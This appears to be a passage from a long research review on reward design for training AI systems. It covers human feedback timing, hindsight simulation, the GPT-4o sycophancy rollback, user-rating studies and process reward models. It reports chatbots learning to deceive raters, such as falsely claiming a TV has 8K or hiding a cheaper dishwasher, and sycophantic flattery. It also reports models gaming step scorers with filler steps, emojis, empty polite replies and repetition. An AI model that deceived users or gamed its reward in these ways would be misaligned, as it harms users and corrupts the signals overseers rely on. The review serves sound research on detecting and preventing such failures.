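Many trainers said they simply rewarded each move they agreed with. Such feedback resembles an advantage plus a constant, which would explain why it suits γ = 0 and causes loops at longer horizons. COACH, a 2017 method, explicitly treats live feedback as an advantage, but relative to the agent's current policy. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) explain in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* that this fits the way trainers praise a behavior less once the agent has mastered it.

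### Choosing clips and adding reasons

*SP3O* (2026), which trains agents on clip comparisons without a reward model, treats clip length as a tradeoff. It assumes that raters estimate what will happen after a clip and often get it wrong. A longer clip pushes this error further into the future, where discounting shrinks it. At γ = 0.99, the error keeps 78% of its weight after 25 steps and 37% after 100. However, raters who can watch only 10,000 steps in total can compare 200 pairs of 25-step clips but only 50 pairs of 100-step clips. The rewards in longer clips also vary more, so an intermediate length works best.

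Studies with human raters have used different lengths for different tasks. For a hopping robot, *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) used clips of up to 200 steps because 50 were too few to judge the robot's behavior, while much longer clips make it harder to learn a reward. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) tested a measure of how well a reward function agrees with human preferences in a racing game, and found similar results on 500-step segments and on full trajectories, which ran from about 2,000 to over 12,000 steps. But the raters had watched the full trajectories, so this doesn't show that they could have judged the driving from 500 steps.

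Clips can also be hard to compare because they show different stages of a task, such as a robot reaching for a door handle and a robot pulling the door open. *STAIR* (2025) tries to pair clips from the same stage. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) instead tests training and interfaces that steer raters toward judging by either partial return or regret, so that their answers fit the formula in use. One version shows raters the calculated regret or partial return of each clip, which is possible only if the designer already knows the true reward.

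Raters can also give reasons for their choices. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, collected 350 comparisons of a simulated off-road vehicle, each with tags such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path." Both clips in a pair showed a whole episode with the same start, goal and obstacles. In such pairs, partial return and regret predict the same preferences if outcomes don't depend on chance. The reward model learned to predict both the choices and the tags, and the agent received the model's scores in addition to the task's own reward.

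With a low weight on the human scores, the vehicle reached its goal without a collision in 67% of runs when the reward model had learned from choices alone, and in 73% when it had also learned from reasons. Adding a simple penalty on large or abruptly changing rewards raised the success rate to 75% without reasons and 78% with them. With a higher weight on the human scores, the penalty alone did best, at 82%, compared with 73% for the penalty and reasons together. Three people who compared the resulting drives without knowing which policy produced them rated the penalty alone about as highly as the combination.

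## Ratings given before the consequences are known

People who compare clips of a robot must predict for themselves what will happen after the clips end. People who rate a chat assistant's answer also judge it by what they expect to happen next, but much of that expectation comes from the answer itself.

Developers of chat assistants adapted Christiano and colleagues' method by asking raters to compare two written answers to the same request instead of two clips. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Some developers also use ratings from users, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Raters and users usually judge an answer before anyone has acted on it.

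### How an answer changes the forecast

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on sale has it. Buying the cheapest suitable set would be worth 1 to the customer, buying nothing is worth 0, and buying an unsuitable set is worth −1. If the chatbot admits that no set is suitable, the customer leaves with 0, as expected. If it claims that the cheapest set has 8K resolution, a customer who believes this with probability p expects the purchase to be worth

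p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−1) = 2p − 1

At p = 0.9 this is 0.8, so the customer buys the set and gives the chatbot a good rating, although the purchase is actually worth −1. If ratings follow expectations, the false claim earns a better rating than the truth whenever the customer is more than 50% sure that it is true.

The chatbot can learn to exaggerate without planning to. Its answers vary from one chat to the next, and those that exaggerate get better ratings on average, so training makes them more common. The effect is weaker when raters can check an answer on the spot, for example by running a short program.

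Liang and colleagues describe the problem with two definitions. Both start from the user's utility over the N steps after the chat:

U = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)

Here sₜ is the state of the world and aₜ is the user's action. The foresight value is the expected utility if the world is as the user believes after the chat. The hindsight value is the expected utility according to a world model, a program that predicts what happens next. The chat influences the user's action in both cases, so a misled customer still buys the television. But the chat can raise the foresight value just by making the user more optimistic, while the hindsight value depends on how the purchase turns out. With an accurate world model, the false claim in the example has a foresight value of 0.8 and a hindsight value of −1.

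Liang and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), shows evaluators a simulated outcome before they rate. This lengthens the evaluation window without making anyone wait, but the optimization horizon is still a single conversation.

The simulation can help even if it is sometimes wrong, as long as its errors don't depend on the answer being evaluated. Suppose it wrongly reports 8K resolution in 20% of purchases, whatever the chatbot said. Buying the unsuitable set then scores −0.6 on average, so the honest answer still scores higher, and a more persuasive lie gains nothing once the customer has decided to buy. The designer can help keep the errors independent of the answer by leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt. But even with independent errors, the false claim would again score higher if the simulation were wrong more than half the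 time.

The simulation also has to run long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that if it covers N steps after the chat, the estimated difference in utility between two assistants is off by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest possible rewards per step. If these differ by 1 and γ is 0.9, the bound is 9 with no hindsight, 3.1 with 10 steps and 0.05 with 50. It covers only what happens after the simulation stops, not errors in the simulation itself.

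### Training with simulated outcomes

Liang and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, in which a chatbot helped a customer choose a product, a restaurant or an online course. The customer had three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot had a list of the features, some of them unspecified, and the customer had to ask about them.

The utility measure resembles the one in the example but takes price into account. An unsuitable choice scores −1 and no choice scores 0. A suitable choice scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays $1,860 when the cheapest suitable set costs $1,438 scores 0.77.

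A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customers, choosing what to buy after each chat and comparing the service of two shops' chatbots. With immediate feedback, it compared them before seeing how the purchases turned out. With partial hindsight, it first saw whether the chosen items met the requirement, and with oracle hindsight it received the full information. The team collected 11,000 comparisons per task and used them to train two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

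On the shopping task, Llama-2-7B trained with PPO on immediate feedback reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a utility of −0.71. Partial hindsight lowered satisfaction to 0.41 but raised utility to 0.18. DPO, which trains directly on the comparisons without a reward model, gave a utility of −0.51 with immediate feedback and 0.18 with partial hindsight. The gap between satisfaction and utility was larger with PPO, which keeps generating new answers and adjusting them to the reward model. Immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered utility on the restaurant and course tasks.

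A less accurate simulation, in which the small assistant model also served as the world model, still helped, with a utility of 0.12 after PPO training. The effects of training on shopping chats also carried over to other subjects. On a test of recognizing made-up answers to questions, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 57% to 50% after training on immediate feedback, but was 58% after training with hindsight.

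The team then recruited 200 people for a study with ten shopping scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used a model trained on immediate feedback and ten used one trained with partial hindsight. Each participant received a requirement, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could then keep or return the item, which gave the regret rate.

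| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A company that collected only the first rating would have seen almost no difference between the models. Early ratings correlated with utility for the hindsight-trained model but showed no significant correlation for the other model. Early ratings are therefore a better guide to utility when the assistant doesn't mislead its users.

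The participants chose from a few set questions and shopped to meet someone else's requirement without spending their own money, so real customers might react differently. The study also used only ten scenarios, as did a separate check on the simulated customers, in which the majority of 30 people preferred the same shop as the language model every time. If the true agreement rate were 74%, a perfect score would still occur about 5% of the time.

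Partial hindsight also allowed a different kind of deception. In one example, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the hindsight-trained chatbot said that only the $950 one did. The customer bought it and found that it had adjustable racks, but learned nothing about the cheaper one. The customer therefore had no reason to complain, even though the utility was 0.81 instead of 1.

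In these tasks, the outcome depends mostly on one feature of one product. Simulating the effects of career or relationship advice would mean predicting how other people respond over months or years. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not capture such chains of events, and that people with different preferences may value the same outcome differently. The method can also fail when the assistant and the world model share an error. If both wrongly assume that a medicine is harmless, the simulated patient will be fine and the bad advice will get a good rating.

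### Raters who lack time or information

Earlier research looked at raters who misjudge an answer because they can't examine it properly. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. On programming problems and questions about long stories, RLHF made the models better at convincing people but not at solving the tasks.

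Later work cast doubt on how much this result reveals about ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered. The reward model was not given the stories. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could score arguments only on how plausible they sounded.

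Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the story experiments with a newer model, prompts for step-by-step reasoning, and full stories for both the language model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, but had stayed near 50% in the original setup. When they cut the stories short again and withheld them from the reward model but kept the other changes, the language model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose.

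Wen's team responded that limited information is a realistic part of human evaluation. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human raters or retrain models on the programming problems. They accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but their result suggests that the size of the problem depends heavily on whether the evaluator has the facts needed to check an answer.

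In a 2024 theoretical study, Lang and colleagues considered evaluators who see only part of what an assistant did. Suppose an assistant installs three programs and one installation fails. If the evaluator sees only the final report, an assistant that leaves out the failure gets a better rating than one that mentions it. Liang and colleagues distinguish this from their own problem, in which the evaluator mispredicts consequences that come after the conversation. The two problems need different remedies, because a complete record of the installation would show the failure, but a complete record of a shopping chat wouldn't show how a television performs at home.

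### The GPT-4o update

A similar problem appeared outside the laboratory when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28. In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

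OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a longer account. The update combined several changes, including new ways of using user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited flattery. It noted that users' ratings sometimes favor more agreeable answers.

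Before the release, OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users and looked at their thumbs ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used ChatGPT. Like the new reward, these measures covered only a short period, so they were poorly suited to exposing the reward's flaws. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. It gave more weight to the users' positive reactions and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

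After the withdrawal, OpenAI started adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to block releases over problems such as deception or unreliability even if user tests looked good, and to value expert testing more. It also planned an optional early testing phase for some releases and said it was revising its feedback methods to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction." OpenAI didn't explain in either account how it would measure long-term satisfaction.

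The episode fits the mechanism described above, but it doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs ratings. OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and published no comparison with a version without the new reward.

### Later evidence from users

Data from another assistant suggests that approval can still be a poor guide. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for cases that might give users false beliefs, replace their own moral judgment or take over important personal decisions. Among 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, about one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of these harms received thumbs-up ratings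 more often than average.

Some users who had sent partners or relatives messages written by Claude later regretted it and told Claude that the words didn't feel like their own. But most users who had acted on false beliefs that Claude had confirmed, such as conspiracy theories, still held those beliefs. Later ratings could therefore reveal harm from the messages but would probably miss harm from the false beliefs, because the users who still held them hadn't noticed that anything was wrong.

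Sharma and colleagues used language models to classify the conversations. They can't show from their data that the harmful features caused the higher ratings, because users who bring personal problems to an assistant may be more grateful for its help. They also note that some people may really want to leave decisions to the assistant. But in a related test that didn't depend on who chose to leave a rating, a reward model designed to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers still sometimes gave the higher score to the answer with more potential for harm.

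In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared early and late ratings of the same chats. Eight people spent two weeks using a browser extension called BITE, which prompted them to rate chats about subjects such as homework, shopping and travel. When they later opened an email that seemed related to a chat, the extension showed them the chat again and prompted them for a new rating. They rated 71 chats twice, on average 44 hours apart.

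Trust ratings changed in 40 of these conversations, falling in 32 and rising in 8. Accuracy ratings fell in 20 and rose in 3. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that the employer had repealed it. Another participant checked several papers after a chat about a school project and raised the accuracy rating.

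The evidence for a general decline is weak, though. Trust was the only one of five measures that changed significantly (p = 0.045), and the change would no longer be statistically significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. More than two-thirds of the captured conversations were about homework. The repeated surveys may also have affected the answers, since one participant said that the surveys had made them more aware of the assistant's tendency to agree.

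### Proposals for longer-term feedback

Gebreegziabher and colleagues propose adding later ratings like these to the usual early ones. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that companies should offer at least one optional mode trained and tested for users' long-term well-being. Immediate preferences would remain the standard for tasks such as coding and summarizing, where users can judge success quickly.

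Their example is a user who keeps asking whether someone is romantically interested in them. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable answer once, but repeating it for weeks can keep the user from facing the situation. A rater who sees one answer at a time would not object. In the proposed mode, users could choose an assistant that carries out requests, one that thinks problems through with them, or a coach that challenges them.

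Anderson and colleagues suggest three kinds of training signal, each requiring more resources than the last. The first scores single answers for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as comforting users without endorsing everything they believe. The second uses a model that predicts from part of a conversation how things will eventually turn out. The third compares whole conversations by their later results, such as less regret or greater clarity.

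Only comparing later results lengthens the evaluation window. A model that predicts results from the conversation could have the same problem as foresight, because the assistant's words influence the prediction. If confident advice has usually preceded good outcomes, the assistant could raise its score by sounding confident. The designer would have to keep checking the predictions against real outcomes as the assistant changes.

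Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, make a broader case for longer-term feedback. They list possible harms of repeated use that a satisfied user may not notice, including weaker skills, emotional dependence and less patience with other people. They also warn against measuring long-term satisfaction with a chat product by whether users keep coming back. Recommendation companies that adopted "long-term value" as a goal mostly measured it this way, which can reward addictive behavior.

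### Attribution, cost, privacy and paternalism

The later feedback comes, the harder it is to connect to a particular answer. Suppose a company randomly assigns users to two versions of an assistant, and a month later 60% of those who received ordinary advice are satisfied, compared with 70% of those who received better advice. The company needs about 350 users per version for an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. If other events during the month shrink the difference to 1 percentage point, it needs about 37,000 per version.

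Such a test shows which version led to better results but not which answers made the difference, so it is more useful for deciding whether to release a model than for training one. Anderson and colleagues suggest using follow-up surveys for evaluation first, and for training only after researchers have validated them. Training with a longer optimization horizon can also allow the multi-step reward hacking that a short one prevents.

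Late ratings also cost more. Christiano and colleagues' raters needed only 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, while Gebreegziabher and colleagues paid each participant $40 to $100 for ratings and daily surveys, or roughly $5 to $11 for each pair of early and late ratings. A large company could afford 10,000 such pairs, but spending more wouldn't shorten the wait. As the Pong agents showed, a reward model needs fresh ratings as the policy changes. If each round of ratings takes a month, five rounds take five months. Simulating outcomes avoids this delay, but only where a model can predict what will happen.

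To time a rating request well, a company also has to know what the user did after the chat. BITE read users' emails for signs of a related event. It stored their browsing history on their own computers and asked permission each time before sharing the relevant part. Most participants were comfortable with this, but three of the eight wanted finer control, such as approving individual web addresses. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that surveillance is a risk and call for minimal, voluntary data collection. However, people who volunteer may differ from those who don't, and users who had a bad experience may have left before the survey arrives.

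Even perfect data wouldn't settle what counts as a good outcome. Someone who ends a relationship after a difficult conversation with an assistant may be less happy a month later but grateful a year later. Denton and colleagues point out that standards of well-being differ between cultures, and that what benefits one user may harm other people. Critics of a well-being mode worry that it would lecture users or impose the company's values on them. An assistant that steers people toward a fixed idea of a good life could replace their judgment with its own, which is one of the harms that Sharma and colleagues looked for.

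In response, Anderson and colleagues propose letting users choose the mode, see brief reasons when the assistant disagrees with them, and overrule it. They concede that default settings and labels would still influence people's choices. Some critics would rather leave training alone and add such options to existing assistants. Anderson and colleagues reply that this wouldn't be enough, because a model trained for immediate approval would still tend to give agreeable answers in every mode.

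## How language models score single steps

Raters of chat assistants usually judge a finished answer. When a language model works through a math problem or a long task, a developer can also score each step while the work is in progress. A step may be a line of reasoning or an action such as a web search. People can't score millions of steps, so developers train another language model, called a process reward model, to do it.

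A step scorer receives the problem and all the steps so far, and returns a number for the latest step, usually between 0 and 1. Many scorers are language models with an extra output layer that produces the number directly. Others write a critique before giving a verdict. The evaluation window normally ends at the step being scored, so the scorer evaluates unfinished work.

### Labels from people

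*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared step labels with final-answer labels on grade-school math problems. Annotators marked the first step with a major mistake, meaning a false statement or a step the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. Every earlier step counted as correct, and that step and all later ones counted as incorrect. This gave 9,856 labels from 1,560 solutions. One scorer learned from these labels. A second learned from final answers alone, so each step was labeled by whether the whole solution reached the correct answer.

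The best system had wrong final answers on 12.7% of problems, down from 16.8% for the best earlier system. Of its correct answers, 3.4% were reached through faulty reasoning, down from 14.0%. This system used the scorer trained on final answers. The version with human step labels did about equally well, at 12.9% and 3.8%. Uesato and colleagues found that the outcome-trained scorer's predictions agreed better with the human step labels than with the final-answer labels it was trained on, though they caution that this may hold only for problems this simple. Both systems had started by imitating solutions written by people. Without those solutions, models rewarded directly for correct answers used faulty reasoning in at least 12.4% of their correct solutions.

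In the version with human step labels, each step was a separate episode, so the optimization horizon was a single step. The model generated 96 candidates for the next step, the scorer picked one, and the model learned to imitate that choice.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used harder competition problems and collected 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. Annotators labeled steps positive, negative or neutral. A valid step that didn't help solve the problem, for example, could be neutral. The scorer estimated the probability that each step was correct and multiplied these probabilities to score the solution. The highest-scoring of many attempts was correct on 78.2% of 500 test problems. On questions from recent science and math exams, this method got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for an outcome scorer and 61.3% for choosing the most common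 answer.

The two scorers were trained on different sets of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment in which only the type of label differed, and the large step scorer provided the labels instead of human annotators. Scorers trained on step labels did better at every amount of data. The team used its scorers only to choose among finished solutions and never trained the solver on the scores.

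### Labels from continuations and judges

To avoid paying annotators, a developer can have a model finish a partial solution several times and count how often it succeeds. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, sampled eight continuations after each step and labeled the step correct if any of them reached the right answer. If each continuation has a 10% chance of success, the step gets a positive label 57% of the time. A positive label therefore means that the model can still reach the right answer, and a wrong step can receive one if the model often corrects the mistake later.

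Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, object that labels based on later outcomes make errors hard to locate, because they depend on what follows the step and on which model continues it. But there may be no better option for agents that use tools. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) observes that the correctness of a single action is often unclear in such tasks and has to be estimated from later outcomes. Where possible, it replaces the learned scorer with a program that checks each step's output against a declared type.

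Labels from continuations are a form of hindsight, since the developer sees how each attempt ends. But the trained scorer predicts the ending from the text so far, so its scores are foresight feedback.

A developer can also prompt a language model to judge each step. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that recent scorers that write a rationale before scoring still learn from human step labels or stronger judges. In *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that absolute scores for single steps miss connections between distant parts of a long solution. Their judge instead compares two whole solutions for efficiency and soundness and gives a short rationale for each verdict. It makes each comparison in both orders, and they keep only verdicts that agree across both orders. This may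 be more reliable, but the feedback no longer identifies which step was at fault.

### Three meanings of a step score

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem before it writes anything. Step 1 restates the problem, step 2 names the unknowns, step 3 finds the key equation and step 4 simplifies it. All four steps are correct, and the chance of success after each one is 50%, 50%, 80% and 80%.

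| What the score means | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The step is correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Success is likely from here | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| The step raised the chance of success | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

A score for correctness rewards restating the problem as much as finding the equation. A score for likely success, which is a value as defined earlier, rewards step 4 for what step 3 achieved. A score for progress, which is an advantage, rewards only step 3.

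The meanings differ even more when a step is wrong. If step 4 contains a mistake that the model usually catches later, the chance of success might fall only to 0.75. The correctness score is then 0 and the progress score is −0.05, but the likely-success score is 0.75, which is higher than for steps 1 and 2, which were correct.

The best meaning for a step's score depends on the intended return. A math tutor has to show students sound reasoning, so a correct answer reached through a false step is a failure. A developer who cares only about final answers may want the model to try steps that look trivial or even wrong, if they help it find a solution.

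### Paying for progress

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) treat correct final answers as the goal and argue that step scores should reward progress toward them. One reason is that search programs that keep only the most promising partial solutions can select a harmful step over a helpful one if they rank solutions by likely success. For example, one step might lower a solution's chance of success from 0.60 to 0.55, while another raises a weaker solution's chance from 0.30 to 0.50. The program would select the first because 0.55 is higher than 0.50.

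Measuring progress by the change in the chance that the model in training will succeed adds little, because reinforcement learning already favors steps that raise that chance. Rewarding those steps again pushes the policy in the same direction, although better estimates could reduce noise. If the model almost always fails, its measured progress is also close to zero at every step.

Setlur and colleagues therefore measure progress with a separate policy, which they call a prover. It tries to finish the solution from the point before a step and from the point after it. The credit for the step is

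Q + α · A_prover

where Q is the trained model's own chance of success after the step, A_prover is the change in the prover's chance, and α sets the weight of the bonus.

The prover must be neither too weak nor too strong. A very strong prover succeeds from anywhere, so no step changes its chance of success. One way to build a prover is to give the model K attempts and keep the best, which raises the chance of success from q to 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ. On a hard problem, a step that raises q from 0.02 to 0.10 counts as progress of 0.08 with one attempt and 0.27 with four. On an easier problem, a step that raises q from 0.5 to 0.8 counts as 0.3 with one attempt, 0.06 with four and almost nothing with 32. Four attempts worked best in the search tests.

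A prover can be weaker than the model it helps, as long as it distinguishes between that model's steps and doesn't rank them in the opposite order. For a model with 27 billion parameters, a prover with 9 billion worked better than one with 27 billion.

On competition math, search guided by progress was over 8% more accurate than choosing among finished solutions with an outcome scorer. In reinforcement learning with two smaller models, adding a bonus for progress raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points over outcome rewards alone and needed about a sixth of the training to match them. Rewarding a strong prover's chance of success instead of its progress produced models that only rephrased the question.

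The bonus works because its optimization horizon is short, meaning that training credits each step only with its own progress. The prover's chance of success is a potential, so if training also credited a step with all later progress, the changes would telescope and the bonus would only repeat the outcome reward. The short horizon keeps the extra information but gives up potential-based shaping's guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same. At α = 1, training can favor a step that raises the prover's chance of success by 0.3 even if it lowers the model's own chance by 0.2.

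### How the combination rule sets the incentive

Once each step has a score, the developer needs a rule for combining the scores. The table shows the results of five rules for the likely-success scores from the example, and for a longer solution that repeats step 4 four more times without changing the chance of success.

| Rule | Original solution | With four repeated steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.6 | 5.8 |
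| Average | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Product | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Minimum | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sum of changes | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning adds rewards up, so every extra step with a positive score raises the total. Gao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, with a reward for correct answers plus the sum of its step scores. It learned to write many short, pointless steps, some of them a single word or an emoji. In one solution, such steps still scored between 0.12 and 0.20, and the total return reached 146.42. A correct answer earned 5 points, less than 42 filler steps at 0.12 each.

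Their first repair, Clip, chooses a threshold η and replaces each score r with

min(r − η, 0)

With a threshold of 0.7, a step that scores 0.9 gets 0 and one that scores 0.2 gets −0.5. Extra steps can no longer raise the total reward, though bad ones still lower it.

Their other repair, Delta, rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets only the reward for the answer. In the example, the four steps get 0, −0.3, 0.8 and 0. Step 2 gets −0.3 because step 3 scores higher, but training also credits step 2 with the 0.8 that follows, so its credit comes to 0.5, its own score. The total for the whole solution is always the first step's score, so padding the solution doesn't raise it.

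Delta resembles potential-based shaping but doesn't have the same guarantee. In the theorem, the leftover potential belongs to the starting state, which the agent can't change, but in Delta it belongs to the first step, which the model writes. With a weight of 5 on correct answers and 1 on step scores, raising the first step's score from 0 to 1 could in the worst case offset a 20-percentage-point drop in accuracy.

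Before training, the model solved 24.9% of test problems. Rewarding only correct answers raised this to 30.6%, but adding the plain sum of step scores to the reward lowered it to 11.2% after one pass through the data. With two repairs to the step scores, Clip and Delta, the model solved 31.4%. Across six models, adding the repaired scores made little difference compared with rewarding only correct answers, changing accuracy on the same test by between −0.4 and +0.9 percentage points.

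In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) instead based the reward on the weakest step. Every step up to and including the weakest gets that step's score, and later steps get nothing. A model can therefore raise the return only by fixing the weakest step, not by adding good ones. The researchers trained their scorer on Lightman and colleagues' human labels.

When the model was trained on the sum of the step scores, training collapsed after 25 updates. General remarks about how to approach a problem scored well, while calculations risked a low score, so the model learned to talk about the problem without solving it. Training on the minimum instead stayed stable for 200 updates. With step scores alone, the best saved version of a 7-billion-parameter math model averaged 49.3% on five benchmarks, compared with 48.3% for training on checked answers, and it learned in about 30% as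 many updates. Combining step scores and checked answers, with known answers for a tenth of the problems, raised the average to 53.3%. Most of the combination's lead came from one benchmark, but it also had the best average for the two other models tested.

Using the minimum step score did not permanently stop reward hacking. After 270 updates on step scores alone, the model began answering with "Thank you," "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. A polite phrase contains no mistake, and the scorer could not detect that no solution would follow. In a variant that compared each step with the average step of other attempts, the model wrote its entire response as a single step.

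Checking answers prevented the empty replies, but another run failed even with these checks. After 361 updates, the answer checker began accepting some long, repetitive solutions because their final answers were right, and training collapsed within five updates. Cheng and colleagues tried giving such solutions no reward, but the model began producing forms of repetition that their detector missed. Bounding the total limits how much a model can gain by adding steps, but it doesn't correct the scorer's mistakes. *VeriGate* (2026) describes such mistakes as a weakness of both direct scorers and scorers that write critiques.

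Scoring a solution by its lowest-scoring step makes sense for proofs, because one false step invalidates a proof. It works less well when a model makes a mistake and later corrects it, because the mistake still sets the score. Jia and colleagues used the same principle to train a scorer from final answers alone, treating a solution as wrong if any part of it is wrong. With a strict version of this rule, the scorer gave meaningful scores only at the last step, where it had the whole solution as input. Spreading some of the credit over all steps fixed this.

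### Judgments used as potentials

If a language model can estimate progress, a developer can use its estimate as a potential and reward only changes in that potential. Several 2026 papers do this and cite the invariance theorem. The theorem applies only if the potentials cancel from one step to the next, no potential is left over at the end of an episode, and training counts the shaping rewards through the end of the episode.

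In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, a language model gives an agent a series of subgoals and rates from 0 to 1 how close it is to completing the current one. The paper claims that even badly wrong ratings can't change which policies are optimal. For a step from state s to s′ under subgoal g, the shaping reward is

F = γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g)

The potentials don't cancel when the subgoal changes. Suppose the agent has just picked up a key, and the rating is 1 for "pick up the key" but 0.2 for the next subgoal, "open the door." The agent received credit for a potential of 1 but gives up only 0.2 on the next step. At γ = 0.99, it keeps about 0.79 as a bonus for finishing the subgoal. Since the system can make new plans during an episode, the agent might collect such bonuses repeatedly. Using the new subgoal in the first term, γΦ(s′, g′), would restore the cancellation.

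The paper's numerical check also gives the final state a nonzero potential, when it should be zero. With a potential of 1 everywhere, the best return changes from 0.9 to 0.71, which is 0.9 − 1 + 0.81. The 0.81 comes from the final state. The optimal policy happened to stay the same, but a potential of −10 in the final state would have made it best never to finish. The training experiment doesn't test this effect, because it ran without shaping to save computing time.

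*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) comes much closer to meeting the theorem's conditions. A small vision language model compares two pictures of a robot's workspace and picks the one closer to the goal. A second model turns these choices into a potential, using the formula Christiano and colleagues used for clips. The potential is zero in terminal states. Whenever it changes, the system recalculates all stored shaping rewards, so old and new potentials don't mix. Every episode in the paper's tests stops at a time limit, and the guarantee holds if the system consistently treats that limit as either a real ending or an interruption.

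The image model's choices were correct only 48% to 75% of the time, depending on the task, while always picking the same position would have scored 49.5%. Shaping still sped up learning on average in every task. When the same kind of learned score was used directly as their reward, agents did poorly on three of five tasks. In a separate test, agents learned to open a door even when every label was deliberately wrong. They did better than agents without shaping, perhaps because the misleading rewards made them explore more.

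Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026) deliberately depart from the theorem in *SHAPE*. Their potential is the share of attempts that succeed when the model has to answer within about 16 tokens. They multiply the potential after each stretch of reasoning by a discount factor that falls from 1 to 0.9 as the stretch gets longer. At 0.9, a stretch that raises the potential from 0.5 to 0.8 receives 0.22 instead of 0.3, and one that leaves it at 0.8 receives -0.08. Each stretch also gets credit only for its own change in potential, so the shaping rewards don't cancel over the solution.

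Ai and colleagues acknowledge that the variable discount can change the optimal policy. They prove the weaker property that correct solutions always receive more total reward than incorrect ones, whatever their length. Compared with GRPO, their method raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average across three models and used 23% to 32% fewer tokens per solution. A developer who wants short solutions may prefer this method to one that preserves the optimal policy, because the original objective doesn't penalize length.

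## What happens when models are trained on step scores

A scorer that rates finished solutions accurately can still be a poor training target, because training pushes the model toward whatever the scorer overrates. Researchers test for this by tracking both the step scores and a separate measure of the final result during training. If the step scores rise while the final results stay flat or get worse, the model is learning to produce what the scorer overrates.

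### Step scores alone

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) ran this test without rewarding correct answers. They used GRPO to train a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from the 2024 AIME, a US high-school math competition. The only reward came from one of two published step scorers. They report step scores above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, but these figures combine two runs that failed in different ways.

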